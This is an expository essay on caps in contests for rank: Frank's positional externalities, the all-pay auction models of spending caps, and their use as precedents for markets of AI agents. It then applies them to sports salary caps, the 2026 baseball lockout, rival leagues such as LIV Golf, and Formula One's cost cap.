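# Limits on contests for rank, from salary caps to arms treaties, as precedents for markets of AI agents

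## Why contests for rank escalate, and when a cap helps

In a positional contest, the reward depends on rank against rivals, not on the absolute level anyone reaches. Elections, league championships, job interviews and arms races all work this way to some degree. A contestant can improve its chances by spending more money or effort, but if its rivals respond by doing the same, the ranking may end up much as it began, with everyone poorer. This pattern is called escalation. Leagues, legislatures and governments have tried to stop it with salary caps, spending limits, drug tests, shop closing hours and arms treaties.

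### Positional goods and positional externalities

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the basic terms in 1976, and Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, later used them to make a case for public policy. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, Frank (2008) defines a positional good as one whose value to its owner depends strongly on how it compares with other goods of the same kind. A positional externality is the loss that one person's extra spending causes others by lowering their relative standing.

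His standard example is the interview suit. Suppose ten equally qualified people apply for one job, all in cheap suits. One of them buys a suit for $1,000. Her odds improve and the other nine candidates' odds fall, so each of them has a reason to buy one too. Once all ten have, each is back to one chance in ten, and together they have spent $10,000. All ten would have done better under a rule that kept everyone in cheap suits, but no candidate gains by following it alone. They also cannot easily agree on such a rule themselves, since candidates for a job rarely know who the others are.

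Contests for rank can escalate even if nobody is vain or envious. Frank illustrates this with housing in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004). In the United States, school quality tends to follow nearby house prices, so a family that wants no more than an average school must keep up with what other families spend on housing, even if it doesn't care about having a large house.

Concern for rank starts a race only when rank matters more in one domain than in another. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), Frank illustrates this with two imaginary choices. Most people would rather have a house of 3,000 square feet where others have 2,000 than one of 4,000 where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Rank matters more for houses than for holidays,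 so people work longer than they would like in order to buy bigger houses. The same reasoning applies to military spending. A country that has less to consume than its rival suffers some discomfort, while a country with fewer weapons may lose its independence, so both move resources from consumption to arms and neither becomes safer. Frank argues that if rank counted equally in both domains, the two pressures would cancel and there would be no arms race. Answers to imaginary choices are weak evidence of how strong these concerns are, but the argument requires only that rank matter more in one domain than in another.

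Rivals can therefore all gain from a mutual limit, and a limit on arms does not violate the freedom of the countries that sign it. Frank's chapter *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (1998) gives many examples of such limits: random drug tests for athletes, rules that fix the age at which children start kindergarten, and informal norms such as the disapproval of showy spending. Frank does not think every positional externality deserves a law. He argues that intervention requires harm to others, and that the harm done by the restriction must also be weighed. He prefers taxes partly because a commission that vetted the building plans of the rich would be costly and intrusive.

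AI agents, systems that act in several steps towards a goal on someone's behalf, could spread this problem to many more markets. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe agents that shop, negotiate and apply for jobs for people or firms, and warn that adopting an agent can be rational for each user even when the joint result is poor. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) gives the example of an agent that polishes one applicant's résumé, which may put rival applicants at a disadvantage. An agent told only to beat its rivals has no natural stopping point, whereas a human applicant gets tired or runs short of money. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) models a debating agent's reward as a weighted sum of the quality of its answer and its success against the other agents. With enough weight on winning, the agent still has something to gain when its answer is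 already good enough. A limited-ambition agent, built to stop at a good-enough result, then loses to one that continues, sometimes by a tiny margin. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a reward based on rank might always go to the model with the most computing power, even while all models converge on the same performance. It is less certain that competition will eliminate restrained agents. In *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* (2026), Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues replaced human participants in laboratory contests according to their performance, and the contests became less intense. Overspending reduces a participant's earnings, and an agent charged for its own effort may also learn to avoid it.

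### What a cap does to two unequal rivals

Unlike Frank's job candidates, real rivals are seldom interchangeable, and when rivals are unequal, a cap on what each can spend can increase their total spending. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale proved this for lobbying, using a model that applies to many other contests. In this model, called the all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins the prize but every bidder pays. Lobbyists who fail do not get their contributions back, just as athletes who lose do not get back their years of training.

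In Che and Gale's *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), two bidders compete for one prize. The stronger bidder values it at v₁ and the weaker at v₂, and each knows both values. The example here uses v₁ = 8 and v₂ = 2.

Without a cap neither bidder can afford to be predictable. If the stronger bidder always bid 1, the weaker could win with slightly more than 1; if the weaker always did that, the stronger would bid slightly more again. In equilibrium both therefore choose their bids at random, with odds that leave the rival indifferent among its own options. The weaker bidder will never pay more than 2, so the stronger could win for certain by bidding 2 and come away with 6. Every other bid it makes must be worth the same 6 on average. A bid of b wins with some probability F, and 8F − b = 6 gives F = (6 + b)/8. For a bid close to zero that is three quarters, which means that the weaker bidder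 must be bidding nothing at all three times out of four. The rest of the time it picks a bid evenly between 0 and 2. The same reasoning from the other side has the stronger bidder always picking evenly between 0 and 2. Their average bids are 1 and 0.25, and the total is 1.25. In general it is

expected total spending = v₂(v₁ + v₂) / 2v₁.

The stronger bidder wins with probability 1 − v₂/2v₁, here 87.5%.

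The weaker bidder used to stay out because the stronger could always outspend it. A hard cap of 0.9, a limit that no one may exceed at any price, makes that impossible. By bidding 0.9, the weaker bidder is now sure of at least a tie. A tie is worth 1 to it, half the prize's value of 2, which is more than the bid, so it bids the cap every time. The stronger bidder must then do the same, since any lower bid loses. Total spending rises to 1.8, and each bidder has an even chance of winning the prize.

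At a cap of 0.5, both bidders still bid the cap, but total spending falls to 1.0. For these values, a cap between 0.625 and 1 raises total spending, and a cap below 0.625 reduces it. A cap above 1, which is half the weaker bidder's value, leaves total spending unchanged. Bidding the cap to tie would then cost the weaker bidder more than a tie is worth, and that bidder still stays out three times in four.

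| Hard cap | Expected total spending | Stronger bidder's chance of winning | Stronger bidder's expected gain | Weaker bidder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 87.5% | 6.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 87.5% | 6.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 50% | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns matter for Frank's argument. Even the cap that cuts spending lowers the stronger bidder's expected gain from 6 to 3.5. Two equal rivals who each value the prize at 8 do better with a cap. Without one, they spend an average of 8 between them, the entire value of the prize, and neither gains anything on average. With a cap of 0.5, they spend 1 between them, each still wins half the time, and each gains 3.5 on average. Equal rivals could therefore plausibly be unanimous in supporting a limit, but a clear favourite has good reason to oppose it.

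A cap may also hurt society. If the prize really is worth four times as much in the stronger bidder's hands, awarding it by coin toss wastes value, and Che and Gale conclude that a cap never raises total surplus and sometimes lowers it. They make an exception for when a company bids against a representative of a diffuse group such as consumers. The group's bid understates what its members have at stake, because each leaves the lobbying to the others, so giving the weaker side a better chance may be an improvement.

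A low cap can also draw in more bidders. Without a cap, only the two bidders with the highest values spend anything. If a third bidder values the prize at 1.8 and the cap stays at 0.5, a one-in-three chance of winning is worth 0.6 to that bidder, so it bids too. The three bids of 0.5 then total 1.5, which is more than the uncapped total.

*Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2016) tested the auction in a laboratory, and the results partly support the theory. The experiment had 240 participants at the University of Bonn, with a prize worth 180 to one player in each pair and 60 to the other. In theory, a cap of 29 should have raised the total bid from 40 to 58. The weaker players did raise their average bid, from 11.7 to 20.2, but the stronger players cut theirs from 35.2 to 25.3, so the total hardly changed, from 46.9 without the cap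 to 45.5 with it. Players had overbid in the uncapped auction, as people usually do in such experiments, while under the cap of 29 the equilibrium was to bid exactly the maximum, so any mistake could only lower the total. A looser cap of 53, which in theory changes nothing, raised the total to about 59, though when ties were broken evenly, the difference from the uncapped auction was no longer significant in the later rounds. A cap can therefore increase total bids, but the model does not reliably predict the level at which it will.

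### Larger and noisier contests

The perverse result depends heavily on having few contestants. In *Bid Caps in Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel (2016) study all-pay contests with many contestants and prizes, such as college admissions. They find that a binding hard cap always lowers total bids when the cost of bidding is linear or concave, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs no more than the last.

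Lowering a cap can make total spending jump when two unequal bidders compete, but not in a crowd, because the effect depends on whom each contestant faces. With two unequal bidders, the weaker faces a strong opponent and the stronger a weak one. Once the cap falls below the critical level, the weaker bidder abruptly starts bidding the maximum whenever it would previously have stayed out, and total spending jumps. In a crowd, everyone faces almost the same field of rivals, so a slightly lower cap changes behaviour only slightly. Gavious, Moldovanu and Sela, in *Bid Costs and Endogenous Bid Caps*, likewise find that a cap does not raise the average bid when costs are linear or concave, in contests of any size where bidders do not know one another's values.

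When costs are convex, meaning that each further unit of effort costs more than the last, a cap can raise the average bid instead of lowering it. In one of Olszewski and Siegel's examples, a large crowd competes for prizes, and there are enough for half of them. Their values for a prize are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With linear costs and no cap, the upper half each bid 0.5 and win, the lower half bid nothing, and the average bid is 0.25. Under a cap of 0.25, everyone with a value above one third bids the cap and has a three-in-four chance of a prize, and the average bid falls to 0.167. If effort beyond 0.25 instead costs four times as much per unit, the winners bid only 0.3125 without a cap, and the average bid is 0.156. With the cap it is again 0.167, so the cap raises the average bid.

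In the convex example, the cap raises the average bid, which is what the judges see, but lowers the average cost to contestants from 0.25 to 0.167. No contestant ends up worse off and most end up better off, so Frank's mutual gain occurs here even though the rivals are unequal. *Bid caps in large contests*, the later version of the paper, focuses on this distinction between bids and costs and shows that hard caps always reduce total costs in large contests, whatever their effect on bids. Total cost is more relevant than bids to anyone worried about waste.

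Chance weakens the case against caps further. In an all-pay auction the higher bid always wins, while the better suit only improves the odds. In *Bid Caps in Noisy Contests*, Fu, Wu and Zhu (2023) analyse contests with several players in which a higher bid does not guarantee victory. They find that an organiser who wants the largest total of bids should impose no cap, which means that a cap in these contests cannot raise the total. The danger that Che and Gale identified is greatest when there are two or three rivals, one is clearly ahead, and the top score takes everything.

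### Hard caps and soft caps

Contestants can exceed many limits that look absolute if they accept the consequences. A soft cap lets contestants exceed it by paying a tax or penalty, and a poorly enforced hard cap works in much the same way, except that contestants risk getting caught instead. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, give the example of Ehud Barak's party in Israel, which won the 1999 election and kept its victory despite later paying a fine of 3.2 million dollars for breaking the campaign finance laws.

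Adding a soft cap, which acts as a tax on spending, to Che and Gale's model leaves expected costs and the chances of winning unchanged. Each bidder in effect decides how much cost to bear, and as long as both face the same schedule of costs, whoever bears more cost makes the higher bid. The tax changes how high a bid a given cost will buy, but it does so equally for both bidders.

With the same values of 8 and 2, suppose there is a soft cap at 0.5 and a tax equal to whatever a bidder spends above it. The highest bid falls from 2 to 1.25. Total outlay still averages 1.25, of which about 0.90 goes into the contest and 0.35 into the tax. The stronger bidder still wins 87.5% of the time and expects to gain 6, so it is no worse off. Society gains if the 0.35 is collected as a fine and used for something useful, but not if bidders spend it on evading detection, which is as wasteful as the bids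 it replaces.

In *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply* (2006), Che and Gale agreed that this result holds for fines, even when one bidder can raise money more cheaply than the other, but showed that it fails for penalties that money cannot measure, such as prison. If both bidders dread prison equally, the threat of it adds proportionally more to the costs of the bidder whose costs were lower. This narrows the gap between them, which encourages the weaker bidder and raises total costs, as the hard cap of 0.9 did.

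Substitution, moving effort from the capped activity to one the cap does not cover, can do the same. Suppose a lobbyist's influence depends on both money and personal effort, and the stronger of two lobbyists is the better fundraiser. A cap on money set between the amounts the two would otherwise spend leaves the weaker one unaffected and forces the stronger into a less efficient mix of money and effort. The contest becomes closer, and their combined cost rises. In Kaplan and Wettstein's version, where both rivals have the same costs, substitution leaves the total cost unchanged, so the effect of a cap depends largely on whether it constrains the stronger rival more than the weaker. Olszewski and Siegel find that in large contests a soft cap always lowers total bids, even if it constrains some contestants more than others, while total costs stay almost the same.

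### Four questions for every limit

Results this sensitive to detail give no general verdict on caps. They do suggest what to ask about each one.

A limit may cap money, hours, equipment or the number of attempts. It may be absolute, or contestants may be able to pay to exceed it. The level of the cap matters as much as what it restricts, because a cap set just below the point where the weaker side gives up can trigger the spending it was meant to prevent.

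A limit on a contest needs verification, a way for others to tell whether a contestant has kept to it. Kaplan and Wettstein cite recollections that clubs got around an old salary cap in British football by paying players in brown envelopes. Rivals who cannot check on one another have to assume that the others are breaking the limit, and a contestant who complies alone falls behind.

When a cap limits one input, competitors can shift their effort to others. The University of Oregon kept to the strict recruiting rules of American college sport but spent 3 million dollars on a locker room for its football team. Such a shift is not always a loss, since a gym may serve more people than a cash payment would, but we can't judge much about a cap's effect until we know what the other inputs cost.

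A cap can give the stronger bidder a reason to leave for a rival contest without one. In the worked example, a hard cap of 0.5 reduces the stronger bidder's expected gain by 2.5, so that bidder would pay up to 2.5 to compete in an uncapped contest instead. The weaker bidder has no reason to leave, because it expected to gain nothing without the cap and now wins half the time.

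## Salary caps in team sports and the rival leagues that break wage restraints

A sports club wins by having better players than its rivals, and very good players are scarce. If one club raises its payroll and the others follow, wages rise but the standings may change little. Most of the big North American leagues therefore limit each club's total payroll. According to *MLB owners propose a salary cap for the first time* (Blum, 2026), the National Basketball Association (NBA) began its modern salary cap in 1984, the National Football League (NFL) adopted one for 1994, and the National Hockey League (NHL) followed in 2005, after an entire season was lost to a lockout, in which owners refuse to let players work. Major League Baseball (MLB) has never had a cap, and its owners locked out the players on 2 December 2026 to get one.

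### How a league computes a cap

The league and the players' union first agree on what counts as revenue and what share of it goes to players. The league then forecasts next season's revenue, subtracts pensions and other benefits from the players' share, and divides the rest by the number of clubs:

payroll per club = (players' share × forecast revenue − benefits) / number of clubs.

Baseball is a $12.9 billion industry, according to *MLB officially locks out players; labor fight risks 2027 season* (Brandt and Blum, 2026). Half of that, divided among 30 clubs, is $215 million each before benefits. The owners' first proposal, in May 2026, set a floor of $171.2 million and a cap of $245.3 million for 2027, both including about $20 million for benefits and bonuses. The midpoint is $208 million. The NHL similarly sets its cap 15% above a midpoint and its floor 15% below it.

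Revenue forecasts are inexact, so the leagues withhold part of each salary in an escrow account during the season and settle up afterwards. Accountants audit the season's revenue and compare the players' total pay with their agreed share. The clubs keep any excess from the escrow account, and the players get back the rest. Because the total is fixed, one player's big contract reduces what the others take home. Bruce Meyer, the head of the baseball union, objects to a cap partly because it would make teammates compete with each other for pay.

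How a league defines revenue matters as much as the percentage the players receive. MLB's owners want to deduct stadium costs before splitting revenue with the players, according to Defector's *Major League Baseball's New Salary Cap Proposal Is As Shady* (2026). They also want to count signing bonuses for amateurs, about $550 million in 2026, towards the players' half. Every $1 billion deducted before the split costs the players $500 million, even though their nominal share is still 50%.

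Verification is easier here than in most contests, because clubs must register player contracts with the league. To cheat, a club has to pay a player outside the registered contract. In August 2026 the NBA was still investigating allegations that the Los Angeles Clippers had done this. *Baseball's salary cap fight is 40 years in the making* (Abrams, 2026) describes a reported $28 million sponsorship deal between the star Kawhi Leonard and a company in which the Clippers' owner had invested. The money was allegedly salary.

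### Hard caps, aprons and the luxury tax

The four leagues differ mainly in what happens when a club reaches the limit.

| League and season | Limit per club | Can a club exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| NFL, 2025 | $279.2 million | No, but it can count bonuses in later years |
| NHL, 2025–26 | $95.5 million, with a floor of $70.6 million | Only with relief for long-term injuries |
| NBA, 2025–26 | Cap of $154.6 million, tax from $187.9 million, "aprons" at $195.9 million and $207.8 million | Yes, at a rising cost in tax and lost rights |
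| MLB, 2026 | Tax from $244 million | Yes, by paying the tax |

Even hard caps leave teams ways to spend above them. An NFL club can pay a signing bonus at once and spread it over as many as five years for cap purposes, so its cash spending in a given season may be well above the cap. For many years, the NHL's cap did not apply during the playoffs. The Tampa Bay Lightning won the 2021 championship with a roster about $18 million over the limit, which was possible because their star Nikita Kucherov had spent the whole regular season on the injured list and returned for the first playoff game. The NHL introduced a playoff cap in 2025–26.

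The NBA's cap mainly restricts the signing of other clubs' players, since a club may exceed it to keep its own. A club whose payroll rises further pays a tax, and above two still higher thresholds, called aprons, it also loses rights. For example, a club over the second apron may not combine several players' salaries in a trade for one expensive player. A very rich owner can ignore the tax but cannot buy those rights back. Che and Gale showed that a penalty with no monetary equivalent, unlike a fine, can bring unequal rivals closer together.

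Baseball's luxury tax is a pure soft cap. The rates depend on how far a club is over the threshold and how many years in a row it has been over. The Los Angeles Dodgers, who have paid the tax for years, opened the 2026 season with a payroll of $415.2 million. At the rates in the agreement that expired on 1 December, a payroll of that size costs them the following:

| Part of the payroll | Tax rate | Tax |
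|---|---|---|
| $244 million to $264 million | 50% | $10.0 million |
| $264 million to $284 million | 62% | $12.4 million |
| $284 million to $304 million | 95% | $19.0 million |
| $304 million to $415.2 million | 110% | $122.3 million |
| Total | | $163.7 million |

A club over the threshold for the first time would pay about $112 million on the same payroll. Each further dollar of salary costs the Dodgers $2.10.

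The Dodgers have paid the tax anyway. In 2025 they spent a record $515 million on payroll and tax, seven times the payroll of the lowest-spending club, and won their second championship in a row. Blum reports that clubs feel the tax has had little or no effect on the Dodgers and the New York Mets. This fits Kaplan and Wettstein's result that a tax on spending changes how much rivals bid but not who is likely to win, as long as everyone faces the same tax schedule.

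The tax also led clubs to substitute deferred pay for current pay. The Dodgers signed Shohei Ohtani for $700 million over ten years, but he agreed to receive $680 million of it after the contract ends. Because later money is worth less, the contract counts as only about $46 million a year toward the tax. By mid-2026 the club owed ten players just under $1.1 billion in deferred pay, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *MLB proposes limiting most free agent contracts to 5 years*. The owners' plan would ban such deferrals.

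### Who gains from a cap

In Frank's example of interview suits, a spending limit saves money that would otherwise be wasted. Spending on players is different because it is also the players' income. Shortly before the lockout, the Mets agreed to pay the pitcher Tarik Skubal $450 million over nine years. That contract uses hardly any labour or materials that could have gone to something else. It moves money from the club's owners to a player, and a cap that prevented it would mostly leave the money with the owners.

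The clubs can all gain from a mutual limit, as Frank's candidates would. But the players, who are the clubs' suppliers rather than their rivals, lose when bidding is limited. A rich club might accept a cap that reduces its chance of winning partly because it saves on wages and becomes more valuable to a buyer.

The leagues' argument that salary caps keep contests close is better than the argument that they save clubs money. Fans pay to see contests whose outcome is uncertain, and a club that outspends all the others may make the whole league duller without being worse off itself. If caps make leagues more even, the public gets more exciting contests in return for some of the wages players lose.

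Economists often measure this evenness by comparing the actual spread of clubs' winning percentages with the spread that chance would produce. If every game were a coin toss, the standard deviation of winning percentages over N games would be 0.5/√N, or 0.039 for baseball's 162 games and 0.055 for basketball's 82. Dividing the actual standard deviation by this figure gives 1 for a perfectly balanced league and more for an uneven one. Historically the ratio has been about 1.5 in the NFL and about 2.5 in the NBA, with baseball in between. The NBA, which has the oldest cap, is thus the least balanced of the three. *The Short Supply of Tall People* (Berri et al., 2005) attributes this to the scarcity of very tall athletes, which no payroll rule can change.

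Comparisons between sports reveal little about the effect of salary caps, since a single star has more influence in basketball than in baseball. In *The Impact of Free Agency and the Salary Cap on Competitive Balance in the National Football League*, Larsen, Fenn and Spenner (2006) instead studied one league over time. Using two standard measures of inequality, they found that wins were more evenly distributed after the NFL's 1993 labour agreement. But the same agreement gave players free agency, the right to move to another club when a contract ends, so the change cannot be attributed to the cap alone. In *Cross-Subsidization, Incentives, and Outcomes in Professional Team Sports Leagues*, Fort and Quirk (1995) argued on theoretical grounds that an enforceable cap should make a league more even and keep its weaker clubs solvent. They also expected caps to be hard to enforce, because clubs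 would have good reason to break them.

The effects of a salary cap on payrolls are easier to see. In hockey in 2025–26, the highest payroll allowed was 1.35 times the lowest allowed. In baseball, which has no salary cap, the Dodgers' payroll on opening day in 2026 was five times that of the Miami Marlins. The hockey players' union accepted an immediate 24% cut in existing salaries along with the cap in 2005. This kind of cap fixes the players' share of revenue but lets pay grow as revenue does, and hockey's cap rose from $39 million to $95.5 million in twenty years.

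The absence of a cap does not guarantee players a constant share of revenue either. By MLB's figures, revenue has grown by 247% since 2003 and player payroll by 149%, so payroll's share of revenue has fallen by more than a quarter. The union nevertheless says that players receive more than half of revenue today, so whether a 50-50 split would raise or cut their pay depends on whose accounts one uses.

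Stars earn more in total without a cap. In baseball, which has none, Juan Soto's contract with the Mets is worth $765 million over 15 years, while the largest contract in the NFL is worth $450 million over ten and the largest in the NBA $314 million over five. But the NBA contract pays the most per season, about $63 million compared with Soto's $51 million, because basketball clubs divide their money among far fewer players.

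### The baseball dispute

Baseball's owners last proposed a cap on 14 June 1994. Their plan would have given the players half of revenue and kept each club's payroll between 84% and 110% of the average. The players went on strike on 12 August, and the World Series, the sport's championship, went unplayed for the first time in 90 years. The owners withdrew the cap in February 1995 under pressure from the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees collective bargaining. At the end of March, Judge Sonia Sotomayor ordered them to restore the old working rules, and the strike ended after seven and a half months. The two sides did not reach a new agreement until 1997, and they settled on the present luxury tax in 2003.

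On 28 May 2026 the owners again proposed a cap, set at $245.3 million, with a floor of $171.2 million. On opening day, eight clubs had been above the proposed cap by a combined $578 million, and twelve had been below the floor by a combined $617 million. If each club moved only as far as the rules required, total pay would rise by about $39 million. The union estimates that the cap would cut salaries by $500 million. Clubs inside the range could also cut back, and the escrow would recover any pay above the players' share of revenue, even if the floor had raised the lowest payrolls. The amount of money that moves between players and owners therefore depends more on how revenue is defined than on the cap and floor.

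In June the owners proposed adding limits on individual contracts. Most free agents could sign for no more than five years and 15% of the cap per season, or $36.8 million. The league said that only seven players earned more than the proposed maximum and that 98% of free-agent contracts would have been unaffected. It also offered to raise the minimum salary from $780,000 to $1 million for players with two years of service. The plan would limit total pay and also shift money from stars towards younger players.

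On 3 November, Major League Baseball revised its proposal to start the salary cap in 2028, with a projected cap of $258.2 million and a floor of $180.2 million. The league said clubs already had too many commitments for 2027 to reduce spending in time, according to TSN's *MLB proposes delaying salary cap implementation to 2028 in talks with players* (2026). The players rejected the proposal. On 18 November, Commissioner Rob Manfred said the owners would not accept an agreement without a cap and a floor, according to Inquisitr's *MLB union chief Bruce Meyer rejects $258.2 million salary cap plan* (2026).

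The league justifies its proposal by the gap between rich and poor clubs. Clubs in large cities earn far more from local television, and before 2026 no small-market club had won the World Series since Kansas City in 2015. Under the proposal, the 30 clubs would share local media revenue equally, and the payroll floor would force the most frugal owners to spend more.

The union replies that the owners want higher profits and more valuable clubs but do not propose to cap either. It argues that a cap restricts players' pay while giving badly run clubs an excuse. Its own plan would make high-revenue clubs share more money and penalise clubs whose payrolls fall too low. The union therefore shares the league's concern about frugal owners, but it would not restrict big spenders. The 2026 season helped its argument when Milwaukee beat Tampa Bay in the first World Series since 1991 between two clubs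 with payrolls in the bottom half. But one season is weak evidence, as are the Dodgers' two titles, because a few lucky games can decide a playoff series.

The last talks ended on the afternoon of 1 December, and the lockout began at 12:01 the next morning (Feinsand, 2026, *Without agreement on new CBA, MLB commences lockout*). It is the sport's tenth work stoppage. On 4 December the two sides still had no plans to meet and might not meet until the new year, according to Inquisitr's *MLB takes $258.2 million salary cap pitch to fans as lockout begins* (2026). The season is due to open on 24 March. Some on the owners' side expect a long stoppage to divide the players, who split over the last agreement in 2022. The union's eight-member executive subcommittee voted unanimously against that deal, but the clubs' player representatives approved it 26 to 4.

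### Rivals that bid up pay

A league that restrains wages is in effect a group of employers who have agreed not to outbid one another. The agreement works only while players have no other league to join. A new league can offer the best players more than the old one pays and still hire them for less than they are worth.

Baseball's owners once held wages down with the reserve clause, a contract term that tied a player to his club for as long as it wanted him. In 1914 the Federal League set itself up as a third major league and ignored the clause, so established clubs had to raise their stars' pay to keep them. Ty Cobb's salary rose from about $12,000 in 1913 to $20,000 in 1915. After two seasons the established owners paid several Federal League owners to close down. The Boston Red Sox then asked Tris Speaker, another star whose pay had soared, to take a cut of at least 40%. He refused, and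 the club traded him to Cleveland.

The American Basketball Association (ABA), founded in 1967, had a more lasting effect. The average NBA salary rose from about $20,000 that year to over $100,000 by 1976. The two leagues wanted to merge as early as 1970, which would have ended their bidding for players, but a lawsuit by the NBA players' union delayed the merger until 1976, when four ABA clubs joined the NBA. The settlement of the lawsuit also gave players a route to free agency, so NBA clubs had to start bidding against one another. Pay continued to rise after the ABA was gone, and the NBA introduced its salary cap in 1984.

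In 1976 the Australian cricket board refused to sell exclusive broadcasting rights to Kerry Packer, who owned the Nine Network. Packer secretly signed about 50 of the world's best players and launched a rival competition, World Series Cricket, in 1977. The authorities tried to ban the players, but that November the English High Court ruled the ban an unlawful restraint of trade. To keep its remaining players, English cricket found a sponsor and raised their fee for an international match from £210 to £1,000. Packer got his television rights in 1979 and shut the competition down.

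### LIV Golf

Professional golfers don't play for clubs and have no salary cap. The PGA Tour, which runs the main men's tournaments in the United States, restrained pay by requiring members to get permission to play elsewhere on the same dates as its events. No other organiser offered comparable money. LIV Golf, a league financed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, tried to draw players away from the Tour with signing bonuses and much bigger prizes.

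LIV Golf's first tournament took place near London in June 2022. The winner earned $4.75 million, while Rory McIlroy earned $1.5 million for winning the PGA Tour's event in Toronto that week. But about 132,000 people watched in Toronto and only a few thousand turned up for the start in London, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi Arabia's LIV Golf Is Running Out of Time* (2026). Prize funds of $20 million became normal at LIV events. Most tournaments cut the lower half of the field partway through and send those players home unpaid, but LIV's fields were small and had no cut, so even the last-placed player earned something.

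The PGA Tour suspended the players who left for LIV Golf and paid the others more. The prize fund of its flagship event, the Players Championship, rose from $15 million in 2021 to $25 million in 2023. The Travelers Championship rose from $8.3 million in 2022 to $20 million in 2023, when the Tour made it one of its events for leading players, now called signature events. The standard prize fund for these events, $20 million, matched LIV's. Players who never joined LIV thus got much of the benefit of the rivalry. In golf the players are also the contestants, so the higher prizes went directly to them, while the two organisers escalated their contest with each other.

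In June 2023 the PGA Tour and the Saudi fund announced a plan to combine their businesses, but they never completed it. LIV kept losing money, and its reported deficit had reached $2 billion by the spring of 2026, when the fund decided to stop financing it after that season (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). National Club Golfer's *LIV Golf, as we know it, is gone and never coming back* reports that the fund said LIV no longer fitted the current phase of its investment strategy, and that a war in the Middle East and investments at home had become more pressing.

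LIV filed for bankruptcy protection on 8 September 2026. BC Partners Credit, an investment firm, had pledged $300 million for a cheaper "LIV 2.0", with a shorter schedule and the players as majority owners. CBS News' *LIV Golf shutting down after debtors bail and players head for exits* reports that several leading players, including Jon Rahm and Sergio Garcia, were not interested in the plan. Another star, Brooks Koepka, had already returned to the PGA Tour. The rescue failed, and on 5 November LIV's lawyer told a court in New Jersey that the league would wind down. The Saudi fund had spent more than $5 billion on LIV in five years.

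### What a rival needs in order to last

LIV Golf had more money than any earlier rival and for five years paid players far more than its own events could support, but it still shut down. Its television audience was growing in its last season (Katz, 2026, *LIV Golf Shuts Down After 5 Years*). But it depended on one backer whose priorities could change, and the stars who had come for that backer's money did not want to stay for a share in a smaller business. A rival needs enough revenue from spectators and broadcasters to pay its players before its backers lose patience.

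A rival league also needs players who are free to leave their old employer and have reason to think they can return. A court ruled that World Series Cricket's players were free to leave. LIV's players took a greater risk because returning to the PGA Tour could involve heavy financial penalties, and their signing bonuses had to make up for that.

None of these rivals survived as an independent competitor, but most of them gained something. Several Federal League owners received payments, four basketball clubs joined the NBA, and Packer got his broadcasting rights. An established league that is losing a bidding war has a strong reason to buy out its rival, and the rival's owners often do better by selling than by continuing. The 2023 agreement was LIV's best chance of a similar settlement.

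Whether players keep the gains a rival league brought them depends on whether teams still have to compete for them once it is gone. Pay fell after the Federal League because the reserve clause still bound players to their teams, while in basketball free agency kept teams bidding. In golf, LIV's offers no longer press the PGA Tour to maintain its larger prizes. Baseball's players have no rival league to turn to in 2026, so their main defence against a cap is to stay united and refuse to play under one.

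## Formula One's cost cap and wind-tunnel limits

Formula One's teams once defeated a spending cap by threatening to form a rival league. In 2009 the sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), proposed a budget limit of £40 million per team for the next season. Eight teams announced they would start their own championship, and the FIA dropped the limit within a week. The present cap, which began in 2021, had every team's approval, according to the FIA (2025), and no team has left because of it.

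Each team designs and builds its own car, and the car usually matters more than the driver in deciding who wins. Teams can therefore always find something more to spend on, such as engineers, new parts or another week of tests. The FIA now caps most of each team's spending and uses a sliding scale to give slower teams more aerodynamic testing than faster ones.

### What counts towards the cap

The cap was $145 million in 2021, $140 million in 2022 and $135 million from 2023, before adjustment for inflation, and it rose to $215 million in 2026. According to Barretto's *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?* (2026), it covers spending that directly affects the car's performance, from research to making new parts, but excludes pay for drivers and the three highest-paid staff, marketing, legal and finance departments, and travel to races. The FIA's *Section D* (2026), the financial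 rules for teams, also exempts engines up to a set price and staff bonuses up to a limit.

The exemptions let teams shift spending to things the cap doesn't cover. A team that has reached the cap can still outbid its rivals for a driver or a famous designer, though it can exempt only three employees other than drivers at a time.

Most of the $80 million rise in 2026 does not give teams more to spend. Inflation and other adjustments had already raised the cap by part of that amount. Williams exceeded the 2025 cap by £627,000, or 0.48%, according to Formula 1's *FIA confirm Williams' minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach* (2026). The 2025 cap was therefore about £131 million, or roughly $165 million at the exchange rate in the 2026 rules. That leaves an increase of about $50 million.

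However, teams must now count costs that used to fall outside the cap. The FIA has abolished a separate limit on equipment purchases, $36 million over four years, and teams now count the yearly depreciation of their equipment under the cap instead. The rule for staff who also work outside Formula One has changed too. If an engineer earning $150,000 spent 60% of the year on Formula One, a team used to count $90,000 but must now generally count the full $150,000. Barretto calls the overall change roughly neutral, but gives no breakdown that would show whether some teams gained room under the cap.

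### Work done by sister companies

Several teams belong to groups that also build road cars or sell engineering services. Such a team could ask a sister company to design a wing and pay it almost nothing. To prevent this, the FIA makes teams count deals with related companies toward the cap at the contract price or the fair value, whichever is higher. If the work is worth $3 million, a team that pays $1 million counts $3 million, and a team that pays $4 million counts $4 million.

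A team must also report on enough companies in its group to cover at least 98% of the group's Formula One costs. It must then add whatever the remaining companies spent on its behalf, apart from exempt items such as marketing.

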